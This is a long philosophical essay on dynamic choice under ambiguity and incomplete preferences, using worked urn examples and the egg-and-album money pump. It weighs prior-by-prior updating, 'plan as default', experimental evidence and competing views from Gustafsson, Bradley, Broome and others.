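An undominated plan remains acceptable when new information arrives, as long as the agent ranks options by unanimity, updates every probability function in its set, and foresaw that it might learn this information. Sally, whose probability for rain ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, learned nothing about the weather between her two bets. Suppose instead that she knows she will hear a forecast after deciding on bet A and before deciding on bet B. Each of her plans must then include what she will do about B after each forecast.

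Under prior-by-prior updating, she conditions every probability function in her set on the forecast. If the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains, a forecast of rain turns a probability p into 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). Her original range of 0.1 to 0.8 becomes roughly 0.31 to 0.94 after a forecast of rain, and roughly 0.03 to 0.5 after a dry forecast. Bet B is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 0.4, and both ranges include 0.4, so after either forecast she still has a preferential gap between taking B and declining it. If she planned to take A and then decline B whatever the forecast, she keeps to that plan.

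Now suppose the forecast is right 95% of the time. After a forecast of rain, her probability of rain ranges from 0.68 to 0.99, and she strictly prefers to take B, although she had planned to decline it. That plan was bad from the start, because she knew in advance how accurate the forecast would be. Planning to take B only after a forecast of rain would have been better under every p. The expected gain is 97.5 cents if p is 0.1 and $11.30 if p is 0.8.

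### The proof

Let π be the agent's plan and n an event after which the agent has a choice. Suppose that after n, the agent strictly prefers another continuation σ to the rest of π. Let π′ be the plan of following π everywhere except after n, and following σ there. The two plans have the same results unless n happens, so for every p in the agent's set P,

E_p[u(π′)] − E_p[u(π)] = p(n) × (E_p[u(σ) | n] − E_p[u(π) | n]).

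The terms with "| n" are expected utilities after conditioning p on n. Because the agent prefers σ after n, the difference in brackets is positive under every p. If p(n) is also positive under every p, the left side is positive too. The agent therefore preferred π′ to π at the start, and π was dominated.

In Sally's case, if p is 0.1, the chance of a rain forecast is 0.14, and B is then worth about $6.96. Multiplying that chance by B's value gives the gain of 97.5 cents. For an agent with several utility functions, the same equation holds for every pair of p and u.

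The converse also follows from the equation. If π′ was better than π under every p at the start, then σ is better than the rest of π under every p after n. So if two plans differ only in what happens after n, the agent ranks them the same way before and after learning n, and any preferential gap between them remains.

Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, prove that a unanimity agent can achieve this agreement only through prior-by-prior updating. They trace the idea to Bewley's 1987 sequel and note that Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton later treated it as a kind of folk theorem. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2008), in *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences*, show that a natural form of dynamic consistency characterizes Bayesian updating of ambiguous beliefs. They assume that outcomes ruled out by the news no longer matter to the agent, whereas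 Faro and Lefort derive this from dynamic consistency.

A different updating rule can make an agent abandon a good plan. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) discusses maximum-likelihood updating, under which the agent keeps only the probability functions that gave the news the highest probability. After the less accurate forecast of rain, Sally would keep only p = 0.8 and update it to 0.94. She would then strictly prefer to take B, although her plan to decline it was undominated. Under p = 0.1, which she has discarded, declining B is still better.

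### When the proof doesn't apply

The proof requires every p to give n a positive probability. Suppose one of Sally's probability functions gives a particular forecast zero probability. If she hears that forecast, she can't condition this function on it, and the others may all favor leaving her plan. The plan could still have been undominated, because changing what she would do after that forecast gained nothing under the first function.

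The probability of n also mustn't depend on the plan. Suppose the investor could earn 150 with a loan that costs 110 to repay. Nobody can force her to repay, but the lender is good at predicting who will and lends only to them. She therefore gets the loan, and a profit of 40, only if she plans to repay. Once she has earned the 150, she prefers to keep all of it. But planning from the start to borrow and keep everything would have been no better than planning to repay, because she wouldn't have received the loan.

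Suppose a borrower plans to repay a loan but will strictly prefer not to once she has the money. Plan as default doesn't help her, because it lets her leave her plan for something she strictly prefers. A lender who can predict this won't lend to her. A counter-preferential agent, which follows its plan even against its preferences, would get the loan and repay it.

The proof also assumes that the agent's values stay the same and that its plan includes a response to the news. The plan can't include one if nobody foresaw the news.

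### Why a maxmin agent changes its mind

Prior-by-prior updating doesn't guarantee consistency for every decision rule. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If it isn't, the agent is told so and chooses between a $1 bet on black and a $1 bet on red.

At the start, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow". Let b be the share of black balls, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

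| Planned bet | Chance of winning at the start | Chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | b / (1/3 + b), from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red | 1 − b, from 1/3 to 1 | (1/3) / (1/3 + b), from 1/3 to 1 |

A maxmin agent compares plans by their lowest possible values. At the start it prefers the plan to bet on black, which is worth 67 cents, to the plan to bet on red, which could be worth as little as 33 cents. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it reverses its preference and chooses red, because the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black could be 0.

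A unanimity agent compares the bets separately under each value of b. At the start, black's chance of winning exceeds red's by b − 1/3. After "not yellow", the difference is (b − 1/3) / (b + 1/3). Both differences are positive when b is above 1/3 and negative when b is below 1/3, so the agent has a gap between the bets at both times. It can therefore keep whichever plan it adopted.

More black balls mean fewer yellow ones, so the prize for yellow exactly offsets the uncertainty about black. This makes the plan to bet on black attractive to a maxmin agent, but the offset disappears once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Under unanimity, the prize for yellow adds the same amount to both plans for any given b, so it never affects the comparison.

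A more general result about the Independence axiom for mixtures of options also distinguishes the two rules. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, discusses a theorem for agents with complete preferences over lotteries. If such an agent ignores outcomes that are no longer possible and treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery, it is dynamically consistent only if it satisfies Independence. Maxmin satisfies completeness but not Independence, whereas unanimity satisfies Independence and leaves some options unranked, which allows the agent to remain consistent.

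Treating the plan as the default can't prevent the maxmin agent's reversal, because the default only settles choices between options the agent can't rank. After learning "not yellow", the agent strictly prefers red to the rest of its plan, so the inertia rule lets it switch to red.

If the maxmin agent foresees that it will switch to betting on red, it values the plan to bet on black at only 33 cents, compared with 67 cents if it can bind itself. It would therefore pay up to 33 cents to commit itself in advance or to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Elga objected to this kind of behavior in maximin.

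Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend a change of preference in a problem like this one. Before the draw, the agent knows its chance of winning under one plan but not the other, and afterwards it knows neither. If it cares about knowing its chances, it has good reason to change its ranking. On their view, a sophisticated agent should anticipate the change, and a resolute agent that stuck to its original plan would be ignoring what it had learned.

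That criticism of resolute choice doesn't apply to a unanimity agent that keeps its plan. Such an agent updates every probability function on the new information, compares the remaining bets again, and still finds no reason to prefer the alternative to the planned bet. It uses the plan only to settle a choice that this comparison leaves open.

### Making the probabilities depend on the plan

A maxmin agent can stay consistent if the way it updates depends on its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff require that, after an event occurs, the agent's original choice remain at least as good as any available alternative that would have had the same results if the event hadn't happened. The agent meets this requirement by applying Bayes' rule to only some of its probability functions, and the plan helps determine which ones.

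In the urn, an agent that planned to bet on black could discard the functions with b below 1/3. After "not yellow", the chance of black would then range from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1/2, so the agent would still prefer black under the maxmin rule.

If yellow paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, because red's chance of winning is 1/3 and black's could be 0. It would keep the functions in which b is at most 1/3, and after learning "not yellow" it would still prefer red. So the agent's probabilities after the same news depend on its plan and the bets on offer.

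The agent could avoid this difference by settling on a chance of exactly 1/2 for each color in both cases. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which they call a hedge. In this urn, the hedge could pay 55 cents if red or black is drawn, and the same as the other bets if yellow is drawn. The agent would still make the same plans at the start. But to keep to its plan after learning "not yellow", an agent that planned to bet on black would need every remaining probability function to give black a chance of at least 55%. An agent that planned to bet on red would need the same for red, and no probability function can meet both requirements.

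Hanany and Klibanoff's approach resembles NARROW, the rule under which Sally's earlier bets shrank her range of probabilities without new evidence. Their agent does receive new evidence, but its conclusions about the color of the ball still depend partly on how it planned to bet. A unanimity agent with a plan as its default doesn't have this problem, because the plan affects only its choice, not its probabilities.

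Another solution is to restrict the set of probability functions from the start. Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition called rectangularity under which maxmin agents can update every function and stay consistent. Roughly, the set must contain every combination of a probability for the news and a probability conditional on the news. Faro and Lefort note that the condition fails in the three-color urn. There, the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" both range from 1/3 to 1. Allowing every combination would let the chance of red be anything from 1/9 to 1, but the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

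Faro and Lefort's model gives one agent two rankings. The first uses unanimity and covers the judgments the agent can justify to others. The second is complete, and the agent uses it when it has to choose. The agent derives the second from the first by a principle called default to certainty, which means taking a sure outcome over a gamble unless the gamble's expected utility is at least as high under every probability function. This makes the second ranking maxmin.

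An agent with gaps in its preferences could therefore also default to certainty, rather than to its holdings, inaction or its plan. In the urn example, however, this default produces the reversal. Faro and Lefort accept this because they think dynamic consistency is compelling only for the first ranking. An agent that also wants its actual choices to be consistent has a reason to default to a plan instead.

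### Why the agent has to remember its plan

The proof shows that an undominated plan stays acceptable, but it doesn't show that choices which look acceptable after the news will add up to an undominated plan. Suppose a fair coin determines which contracts the clarinettist can choose between next season. She scores each contract by her worldly standards and by her artistic ones:

- On heads, she can choose a commercial tour, which scores (3, 0), or a chamber festival, which scores (0, 4).
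- On tails, she can choose a film recording, which scores (4, 0), or a new-music residency, which scores (0, 3).

After either result of the toss, each contract is better by one standard and worse by the other, so she has a preferential gap between them. Before the toss, she can compare four plans by their average scores.

| On heads | On tails | Worldly average | Artistic average |
|---|---|---|---|
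| Tour | Recording | 3.5 | 0 |
| Festival | Residency | 0 | 3.5 |
| Festival | Recording | 2 | 2 |
| Tour | Residency | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last plan is worse than the third by both standards. The other three are undominated. If she adopts any of those and treats it as her default, she keeps to it however the coin lands.

Suppose she forgets her plan, or never made one, and chooses an acceptable contract after the toss. She might take the tour if the coin lands heads and the residency if it lands tails. Each choice belongs to a different undominated plan, but together they make up the dominated plan.

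Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, doesn't prevent this. It rules out the dominated plan at the start, but it allows the tour after heads, as part of the first plan, and the residency after tails, as part of the second. To avoid mixing the two plans, she has to remember which one she adopted.

Since the coin lands only one way, nobody could identify a mistake from what she did in one season, but the loss is clearer over many. If she faced the same toss 100 times and always mixed the plans in this way, she would expect a total of 150 by each standard, compared with 200 by each from the festival and the recording.

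### Do people keep to their earlier choices?

Experiments with urns suggest that people often don't keep to an earlier plan when new information arrives, although none of the evidence here directly tests whether they treat the plan as the default. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) recruited 90 people in Mannheim and showed them a bucket of 30 balls. Ten were yellow, and the other 20 were blue or green in unknown proportion. Subjects first chose between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue, and then between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They made the same two choices again for a draw that could not be green. Each winning bet paid €4.

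Subjects also rated how strongly they liked each choice. The researchers treated a rating of zero as indifference and excluded the six people who gave that rating. Of the remaining 84 subjects, 46 were ambiguity-averse. In the first pair of choices, they bet on yellow and then on "blue or green", the bets with known chances.

The researchers checked two properties. Subjects were dynamically consistent if they made the same choices with and without the news. They satisfied what the researchers call consequentialism if the prize for green no longer affected their choice between yellow and blue once green was impossible. Consequentialism is close to separability. An ambiguity-averse subject can't satisfy both properties in this experiment.

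| Ambiguity attitude | Both | Consequentialism only | Dynamic consistency only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (46) | 0 | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Neutral (32) | 21 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Seeking (6) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 77.4% of subjects satisfied consequentialism and 32.1% were dynamically consistent. Among subjects who weren't ambiguity-neutral, 12% were dynamically consistent, less than the 25% that random choices would have produced. The published version, *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), also finds that more subjects satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency, and that the difference is stronger among ambiguity-averse subjects.

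The 2009 researchers also compared two ways people might update, which were updating every probability function and maximum-likelihood updating. When they sorted ambiguity-averse subjects by which rule their choices fit, 82.9% fit the first. These subjects seem to have updated much as a maxmin agent would in the urn with red, black and yellow balls, and changed their bets accordingly.

The experiment is weaker evidence about plans because each of the four choices was a separate bet with its own draw, so the first two didn't commit subjects to anything later. A unanimity agent would also have had a gap in each choice and could have chosen any of the patterns in the table. To keep to its earlier choices, it would have had to regard them as a plan for the later draws, which the experiment gave it little reason to do.

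Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, came closer to testing a plan. Their 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on the color of a card drawn from a bag of 200, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each card had a number, and half the cards of each color were odd. Subjects first picked a color to bet on if the card was odd and a color to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and picked a color again.

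About 42% of subjects were ambiguity-neutral, and roughly two thirds of these satisfied both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. About a third of all subjects were ambiguity-averse. Most of them satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism.

This design contains a real version of the clarinettist's problem. Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the proportion of blue to yellow. Betting on red in both cases wins on only 66, so a unanimity agent prefers the mixed bet at the start. But once it learns that the card is odd, it has a preferential gap between blue and red, because the 100 odd cards include 33 red ones and anywhere from 1 to 67 blue ones. If it switched to red, and would also have switched had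 the card been even, it would be following the worse plan of betting on red in both cases. With its original plan as the default, it would stay with blue.

Subjects who did nothing after the signal didn't automatically keep their first bet. Each subject had drawn a sealed envelope at the start that determined which choice would count for payment, so the second choice was a new bet and not a decision to leave the old one. In a direct test, the earlier plan would take effect unless the subject changed it.

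A reversal alone does not show whether the person expected it. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* addresses this by sorting subjects who depart from standard expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. It rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects in its experiment.

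## Why should a plan made earlier count for anything now?

An agent that treats an undominated plan as its default can avoid losses over a sequence of choices. That is a reason to be an agent that keeps to its plans, but it may not be a reason to keep to a particular plan when the time comes. Gustafsson argues that it isn't, using the last step of the precaution money pump. In this pump, a dealer makes four offers to the owner of an egg. Suppose she planned to refuse them all and has refused three. She can now keep the egg (A) or swap the egg and a dollar for an album (B−). One offer earlier, she could have had the album for the egg alone (B).

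When she made her plan, she didn't prefer it to the plan that ends with B−, because she has a preferential gap between A and B−. She ruled out the B− plan only because the plan that ends with B was better. She has since turned down B, so that objection no longer applies. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in taking B−. Taking it would make her refusal of B look like a mistake, but she made that choice at the third offer and can't correct it at the fourth.

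She also had no reason to choose the egg over the album when she made the plan. She has a gap between A and B, so she could just as well have planned to take the album at the third offer. A defender of plan as default therefore has to explain why she should follow a plan she picked more or less arbitrarily.

### Separability and sunk costs

The objection rests on separability. At the fourth offer the owner can no longer get B, so B shouldn't affect what is rational for her then. In support, Gustafsson argues that if the owner swaps the egg for the album and then pays a dollar to swap back, she should regret only the first swap, because she doesn't prefer the album to what she got for it in the second.

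On this view, the lost chance to get something for free is a sunk cost. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, a philosophy article that reaches a similar conclusion, illustrates sunk costs with an example from David Ramsay Steele. Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she wouldn't think an identical natural half-canal worth completing, she shouldn't complete this one, however much she has spent.

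If Hillary finishes the canal because of what she has spent, she chooses something worse than the alternative. The owner doesn't do that by keeping the egg because of her plan, since she doesn't prefer B− to the egg. Plan as default also doesn't require her to think about what she has lost. Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, is more exposed to the objection, since it rules out B− precisely because she could have had B.

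Separability allows the past to matter when it changes what an outcome is like. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson explains that giving it to Benjamin after the toss would be unfair, so the two outcomes now differ in something she cares about. He denies that keeping to a plan matters in the way fairness does here, because he thinks it irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. He acknowledges that this restricts what a rational agent may care about, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't do.

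Another argument for separability, which Seamus Bradley attributes to Brian Hedden in *Pick the sugar*, is that what is rational for an agent depends only on its present state of mind. But that state includes any intentions the agent still has. Two owners at the fourth offer, one intending to keep the egg and the other intending to swap it, differ in their present states of mind as well as their histories. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't exclude these intentions. Excluding them requires a stricter premise, which Bradley discusses separately, that rational choice depends only on the agent's preferences.

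### Is following the plan permitted or required?

If separability is true, the owner may keep to her plan, but taking B− would not be irrational, so Gustafsson's precaution argument still implies that she should pay a dollar at the first offer. If rationality instead requires her to keep to the plan, she has no reason to pay, but separability is false. A defender of plan as default can therefore answer the precaution argument on its own terms only by giving up separability.

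The question is whether leaving the plan is irrational, not whether following it is permitted. Gustafsson distinguishes the two questions because he thinks that when an agent has a preferential gap between two options, neither option is irrational, but neither is positively permitted.

The owner could also reply that she has nothing to guard against, because she knows that she breaks ties in favor of her plan. Gustafsson suspects that this reply is tempting because it resembles another one, that it would be irrational for her to violate her tie-breaking rule. The second reply would block his argument, but it contradicts separability.

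Rabinowicz's view that an agent can rationally expect to follow its plan lies between the two. Someone who has kept to her plans for years has good evidence that she will keep the egg at the fourth offer. Rabinowicz gives up the separability of preferences. But relying on such evidence doesn't violate separability in Gustafsson's sense, because that concerns what is rational at a node, not what the agent will do there.

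This position runs into difficulty when a reasonable expectation turns out to be wrong. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, confidently expecting to keep the album, and then pays a dollar to swap back. If her expectation was reasonable, so was the first swap. By separability, the second swap wasn't irrational either. So either it wasn't irrational for her to lose the dollar, or the sequence was irrational even though neither swap was.

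Rabinowicz accepts that a sequence can be irrational in this way, and Gustafsson reports that Rabinowicz suggested a similar case, in which the agent wrongly believes that she will choose B. Gustafsson objects that banning only the sequence gives no guidance at any particular moment. This matters little to someone who reliably keeps to her plans, because her habit already guides her. It matters more to someone without the habit, because she can't yet expect to follow her plans and Rabinowicz's position gives her no reason to follow the one she has.

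### Does an intention give the agent a reason?

Most philosophers reject the simplest argument for following a plan, which is that forming an intention creates a reason to act on it. If it did, a person could give herself a reason to do something pointless just by deciding to do it. This is called the bootstrapping objection, and Michael Bratman, who developed the best-known theory of planning, accepts it.

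Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a problem for the view that intending to do something gives you a reason to do it. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would get the money in the morning and could keep it without drinking the toxin. If her intention created a reason to drink, she would have a reason to make herself ill for nothing. Plan as default doesn't have this result, because by the afternoon she strictly prefers not to drink. A good defense of the rule should therefore explain why plans matter when there is a preferential gap between options, without implying that she must drink the toxin.

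Bratman's planning theory starts from the fact that people don't have time to constantly reconsider everything, and need to coordinate with others and with their future selves. Plans help with this only if they are fairly stable, so it makes sense to have a habit of not reopening settled questions unless something prompts it. A clarinettist who has planned a musical career can practice and accept engagements without asking herself every week whether she should have studied law.

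This is a good reason for stability, but it isn't specific to gaps, since it applies equally to plans that the agent strictly prefers. It can also lead someone to carry out a plan that she would have dropped if she had thought about it again. And it helps least when the agent has already reconsidered. At the fourth offer, the owner has already compared A with B− and found no preference, so sticking to the plan can't save her that effort.

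Bratman's theory doesn't support complete stubbornness, though. Gustafsson cites Bratman in rejecting the main argument for counter-preferential choice.

*Are intentions reasons?* (Broome 2001) separates reasons from requirements of consistency. Someone who intends an end is required to intend the means she believes necessary, but this gives her no reason to take those means if the end isn't worth pursuing. Similarly, an intention requires her to act on it unless she repudiates it, and she may repudiate it without a reason. In Broome's later, more exact version of this requirement, a person who intended something earlier must either still intend it or be considering whether to do it, unless something has happened to cancel the intention.

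This requirement rules out little, as Broome's example of Abraham, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows. Abraham violates it if he reaches the foot of the mountain still intending to obey God and simply wanders home. If he instead reconsiders and decides to save his son, he violates nothing, because he has repudiated his intention, yet he ends up just as badly off.

Broome's requirement doesn't make anyone drink the toxin, since a person can repudiate the intention to drink it. But the egg's owner can also repudiate her plan at the fourth offer and take B−. The requirement would prevent this only if it were combined with a rule against repudiating an intention unless she strictly prefers something else. That rule is plan as default, so using it to argue for plan as default would be circular.

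### A reason that applies only to gaps

Bradley offers a defense that applies only to gaps. He uses a puzzle of Hedden's about someone who can't rank a scuba holiday against a safari. There are two boxes, each containing a ticket for one of the holidays. On Monday, she puts $50 in one box, and on Tuesday, she takes one. The $50 isn't enough to give her a preference between the holidays, so if she puts it in the safari box, she may still take the scuba box. She would then go scuba diving without the $50, although she could have had both by putting the money in the scuba box.

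When preferences don't determine a choice, the agent still has to pick something, and Bradley argues that some ways of picking are more rational than others. He concludes that an option isn't permissible just because the agent prefers nothing else to it. He proposes picking consistently with one's earlier choices. Putting the money in the safari box commits the agent to taking that box. Bradley compares this to making an assertion, which commits a speaker to its logical consequences, including those she hasn't thought of. Unlike plan as default, his rule therefore covers an agent that never made a plan for Tuesday.

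Bradley defends the rule by arguing that the agent has to pick somehow, and that a general policy of honoring such commitments prevents losses. He compares it to a policy of regular exercise, which can be worthwhile even if there is no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday. The policy for gaps is easier to justify than the one for exercise, because someone who would rather stay in bed has to act against her preference in order to exercise, whereas someone taking the safari box doesn't. Bradley's argument also doesn't support drinking the toxin, since a person who strictly prefers not to drink has no preference gap for the policy to settle.

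The argument still faces Gustafsson's dilemma. Bradley leaves open whether the rule requires the agent to take the safari box or only recommends it. If the rule only recommends it, taking the other box isn't irrational and the case for caution returns. If the rule requires it, what the agent should do on Tuesday depends on what she did on Monday.

Bradley says that his theory is consistent with separability if separability applies only to choosing on the basis of preferences, not to picking between options when the agent has no preference. But Gustafsson explicitly counts picking as choosing, so Bradley has to restrict the principle. The restriction seems reasonable, because honoring sunk costs usually does harm by leading people to choose something worse, and that can't happen when they have no preference between the options.

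*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* answers a similar reply by saying that agents may use the past as a tie-breaker but don't have to. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could let her past spending decide, but requiring her to would be too strict. The example is a poor test of Bradley's rule, though. Hillary's money is gone whichever option she picks, and she is indifferent between them, so she gains nothing by being consistent, whereas in the holiday puzzle consistency determines whether the agent gets the $50.

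### Is the losing sequence irrational at all?

Plan as default doesn't need to be a requirement if the losses it prevents aren't irrational. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends this view by showing that three plausible principles conflict:

- **Comparative Money Pump Principle.** Where no risk is involved, it is less rational to perform a sequence of choices that one knows in advance will turn out worse than another available sequence than to perform one of which one doesn't know this.
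- **Sequence-Constituent Principle.** If one sequence is more rational than another, some of their individual choices must differ in rationality, in favor of the more rational sequence.
- **Rationality-Availability Principle.** Where only values matter, one option is more rational than another only if some difference in value between the available options favors it.

The third principle is a form of separability. Two versions of the owner's problem show the conflict. In the first, she turns down the egg plus a dollar and takes the album, and the dealer then offers to swap it for the egg alone. In the second, she turns down the album plus a dollar and takes the egg, and the dealer then offers to swap it for the album alone. In both, she knows all the offers in advance.

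In both versions, switching is less rational than staying by the first principle, because it leaves her with something worse than an option she turned down. By the second principle, this difference in rationality must lie in her last choice, since her first choice is the same whether she later stays or switches. But in both versions her last choice is between the plain egg and the plain album. By the third principle, some difference in value between the two items would then have to favor the album in the first version and the egg in the second, which is impossible because the items are the same in both.

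The article keeps the second and third principles and rejects the first. Without the second, it argues, a choice could be rational in itself but irrational as the end of a sequence, and the agent would need to know which assessment to follow. If neither takes priority, she has no overall answer about what is rational. If the assessment of the single choice always takes priority, the assessment of the sequence makes no difference. If the assessment of the sequence sometimes takes priority, the third principle is false.

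Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, defends his view that apparent gaps come from the vagueness of "better". Someone who agrees might still reject the second principle. Each precise way of understanding the word gives a ranking of the options. One ranking may favor setting out for the mountain and another may favor turning back, while none favors doing both in succession. The sequence would then be definitely wrong even though neither step was definitely wrong. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* discusses this response and replies that it must still determine what the agent should do at the second step.

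To support rejecting the first principle, the article compares an agent at different times to different players in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both rationally defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated. The article describes a related game in which two parents with the same preferences choose something for their child. The first picks A or B, and the second can keep that choice or switch to a slightly worse version of the other option (A− or B−). If the first picks A and the second switches, the child gets B−, although both parents prefer B.

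Neither parent could have produced an outcome they both prefer to B− by changing only their own choice. If the first had picked B and the second had still switched, the child would have got A−. If the second had not switched, the child would have got A. The parents have no preference between B− and either A− or A. The article concludes that neither parent acted irrationally, and that the same is true of one person who makes both choices.

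Hedden had compared money pumps to the prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson replied that the players in the dilemma want different things, whereas an agent's earlier and later selves in a money pump share the same preferences and the later self knows what the earlier one chose, so they should be able to coordinate. In the game with the parents, the players also share the same preferences. The article argues that the later player's knowledge doesn't matter, because knowing what the first parent picked doesn't give the second parent a preference.

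But the parents have a weaker excuse for a bad outcome than players in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates in the dilemma gives up something they prefer, whereas the second parent can stay with the first parent's choice without doing so. The parents therefore have a good reason to agree that the second will always stay, since this would avoid the bad outcome, even if it wouldn't be irrational for the second parent to break the agreement.

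### When the agent has changed its mind

Sarah Moss's work on imprecise probabilities suggests that some but not all losing sequences are rational. As Bradley describes her view, an agent with a gap in its preferences identifies with one of the complete rankings that fit them and does what is best on that ranking. If the owner identifies with a ranking that puts the album above both versions of the egg, she swaps the egg for the album and keeps it. If she later identifies with a ranking that puts both versions of the egg above the album, she pays a dollar to swap back.

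Her loss then comes from a change of mind, and some changes of mind are reasonable. Moss discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Bradley suggests that a change of heart about a conflict that serious could override an earlier commitment. It is harder to defend someone who loses a dollar because she changed her rankings for no reason between two of the dealer's offers.

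Bradley objects that Moss's view rules out a compromise that is nearly best on every ranking but best on none. Suppose one contract scores 9 by both the clarinettist's worldly and artistic standards, a second scores 10 by the worldly standard and 0 by the artistic one, and a third scores 0 by the worldly standard and 10 by the artistic one. If those two standards give her only complete rankings, the view doesn't permit her to choose the first contract. Bradley also objects that the view requires a large change in an agent's attitudes each time she makes such a choice. Plan as default avoids both problems. The compromise is undominated, so the clarinettist can plan to take it, and her preferences stay incomplete while she carries out the plan.

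### What each position gives up

| Position | Claim it gives up |
|---|---|
| Gustafsson | Preferential gaps can be rational. |
| Plan as default, as a requirement of rationality | What is rational now never depends on options or plans from the past (separability). |
| Bradley | Separability applies even where preferences leave a choice open. |
| Rabinowicz | An irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. |
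| *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* | Knowingly ending up with a worse outcome makes a sequence less rational. |
| Moss | Such a sequence is irrational even if the agent has reasonably changed its mind. |

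## When does an old plan stop being a good default?

If an agent adopts an undominated plan in a tree it knows, and its preferences stay the same, it never comes to prefer leaving that plan. But in practice, agents often face something they didn't foresee. Suppose the clarinettist plans to play in an orchestra for five years and then take up a reserved place at a law school. Her plan can fail in four ways.

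| What happens | Example | What the inertia rule prescribes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen option appears | A film studio offers her a contract | Keep the plan unless she strictly prefers the contract | Whether accepting would lead to better offers |
| Unforeseen evidence arrives | Law graduates turn out to struggle to find work | Keep the plan unless she now strictly prefers something else | How to revise her probabilities |
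| Her preferences change | She loses interest in law | Compare the options by her present preferences | Whether a passing change should count |
| The plan becomes impossible or doesn't cover the situation | The law school closes | Nothing, because she has no default | Which option to take |

### Offers that arrive unannounced

An agent can't plan for offers she doesn't expect. If the egg's owner expects no offers, she plans to keep the egg, so treating her plan as the default works much like treating what she already holds as the default.

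One guarantee survives. Let x₀ be the outcome of her first plan, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be the outcomes of the plans she later switches to. She switches only to something she strictly prefers, so

xₖ ≻ … ≻ x₂ ≻ x₁ ≻ x₀.

If her preferences are transitive, she prefers xₖ to every earlier outcome in the series, so she never ends up with something worse than what she was already heading for. The proof assumes that her preferences stay the same and that she can carry out each plan until she chooses to leave it.

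Without transitivity, the guarantee fails. Gustafsson's academic has cyclic preferences among three professorships. He could accept three surprise offers in a row, each for a job he prefers to his current one, and end up back in the job he started with. If he paid a little for each move, he would be worse off than when he started.

The guarantee also doesn't cover outcomes that the owner never hears about. Suppose a dealer offers her the album (B) for the egg (A), without mentioning that he would then return the egg with a dollar (A+). She has a preferential gap between A and B, so she refuses, and the dealer leaves. If she had known the whole tree, plan as default would have got her A+ or B.

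A dealer who planned to charge her a dollar for the egg's return could have opened with the same offer. She can't tell the two dealers apart, so no rule based only on her preferences and what she knows could lead her to accept one offer and refuse the other. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* attributes this kind of loss to the agent's unawareness rather than to gaps in its preferences. An agent with complete preferences could also keep A and regret it later if it was indifferent between A and B.

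Petersen therefore uses a weaker standard when an agent's awareness grows. The agent fails only if it could still have reached an acceptable outcome of the enlarged tree after its awareness grew, but did not reach one. The owner who keeps the egg meets this standard, because she could no longer get A+ by the time she could have learned of it.

To meet the standard, Petersen extends dynamic strong maximality to a global version. The agent attaches the newly discovered tree to the old one at the point it has reached. If some of the plans acceptable from there would also have been acceptable at the start of the combined tree, among all the plans available then, it rejects the others. The rule ignores how the branches the agent didn't take might have grown. Petersen assumes transitivity here, because otherwise an agent could choose one of two options separated by a preferential gap and then discover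 that only the other was acceptable.

Suppose the owner swapped the egg for the album, intending to keep it, and the dealer now makes a surprise offer:

- **The egg minus a dollar (A−).** The global rule has her refuse, because she could have kept A. Plan as default also has her refuse, because she doesn't prefer A− to the album.
- **The egg plus a dollar (A+).** The global rule lets her accept or refuse. Plan as default has her refuse, because she doesn't prefer A+ to the album.

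Plan as default is therefore more restrictive than it needs to be, although keeping the album isn't a loss by her own standards.

A resolute agent faces a harder problem, because it may have committed to a plan before it knew about an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin raise this problem for early AI systems that commit too soon. When their agents become aware of something new, they revise their original probabilities and use the revised ones to reconsider the commitment. If the owner asked which plans she would have accepted had she known about the surprise offer, she would rule out A− and allow A+, as under Petersen's global rule.

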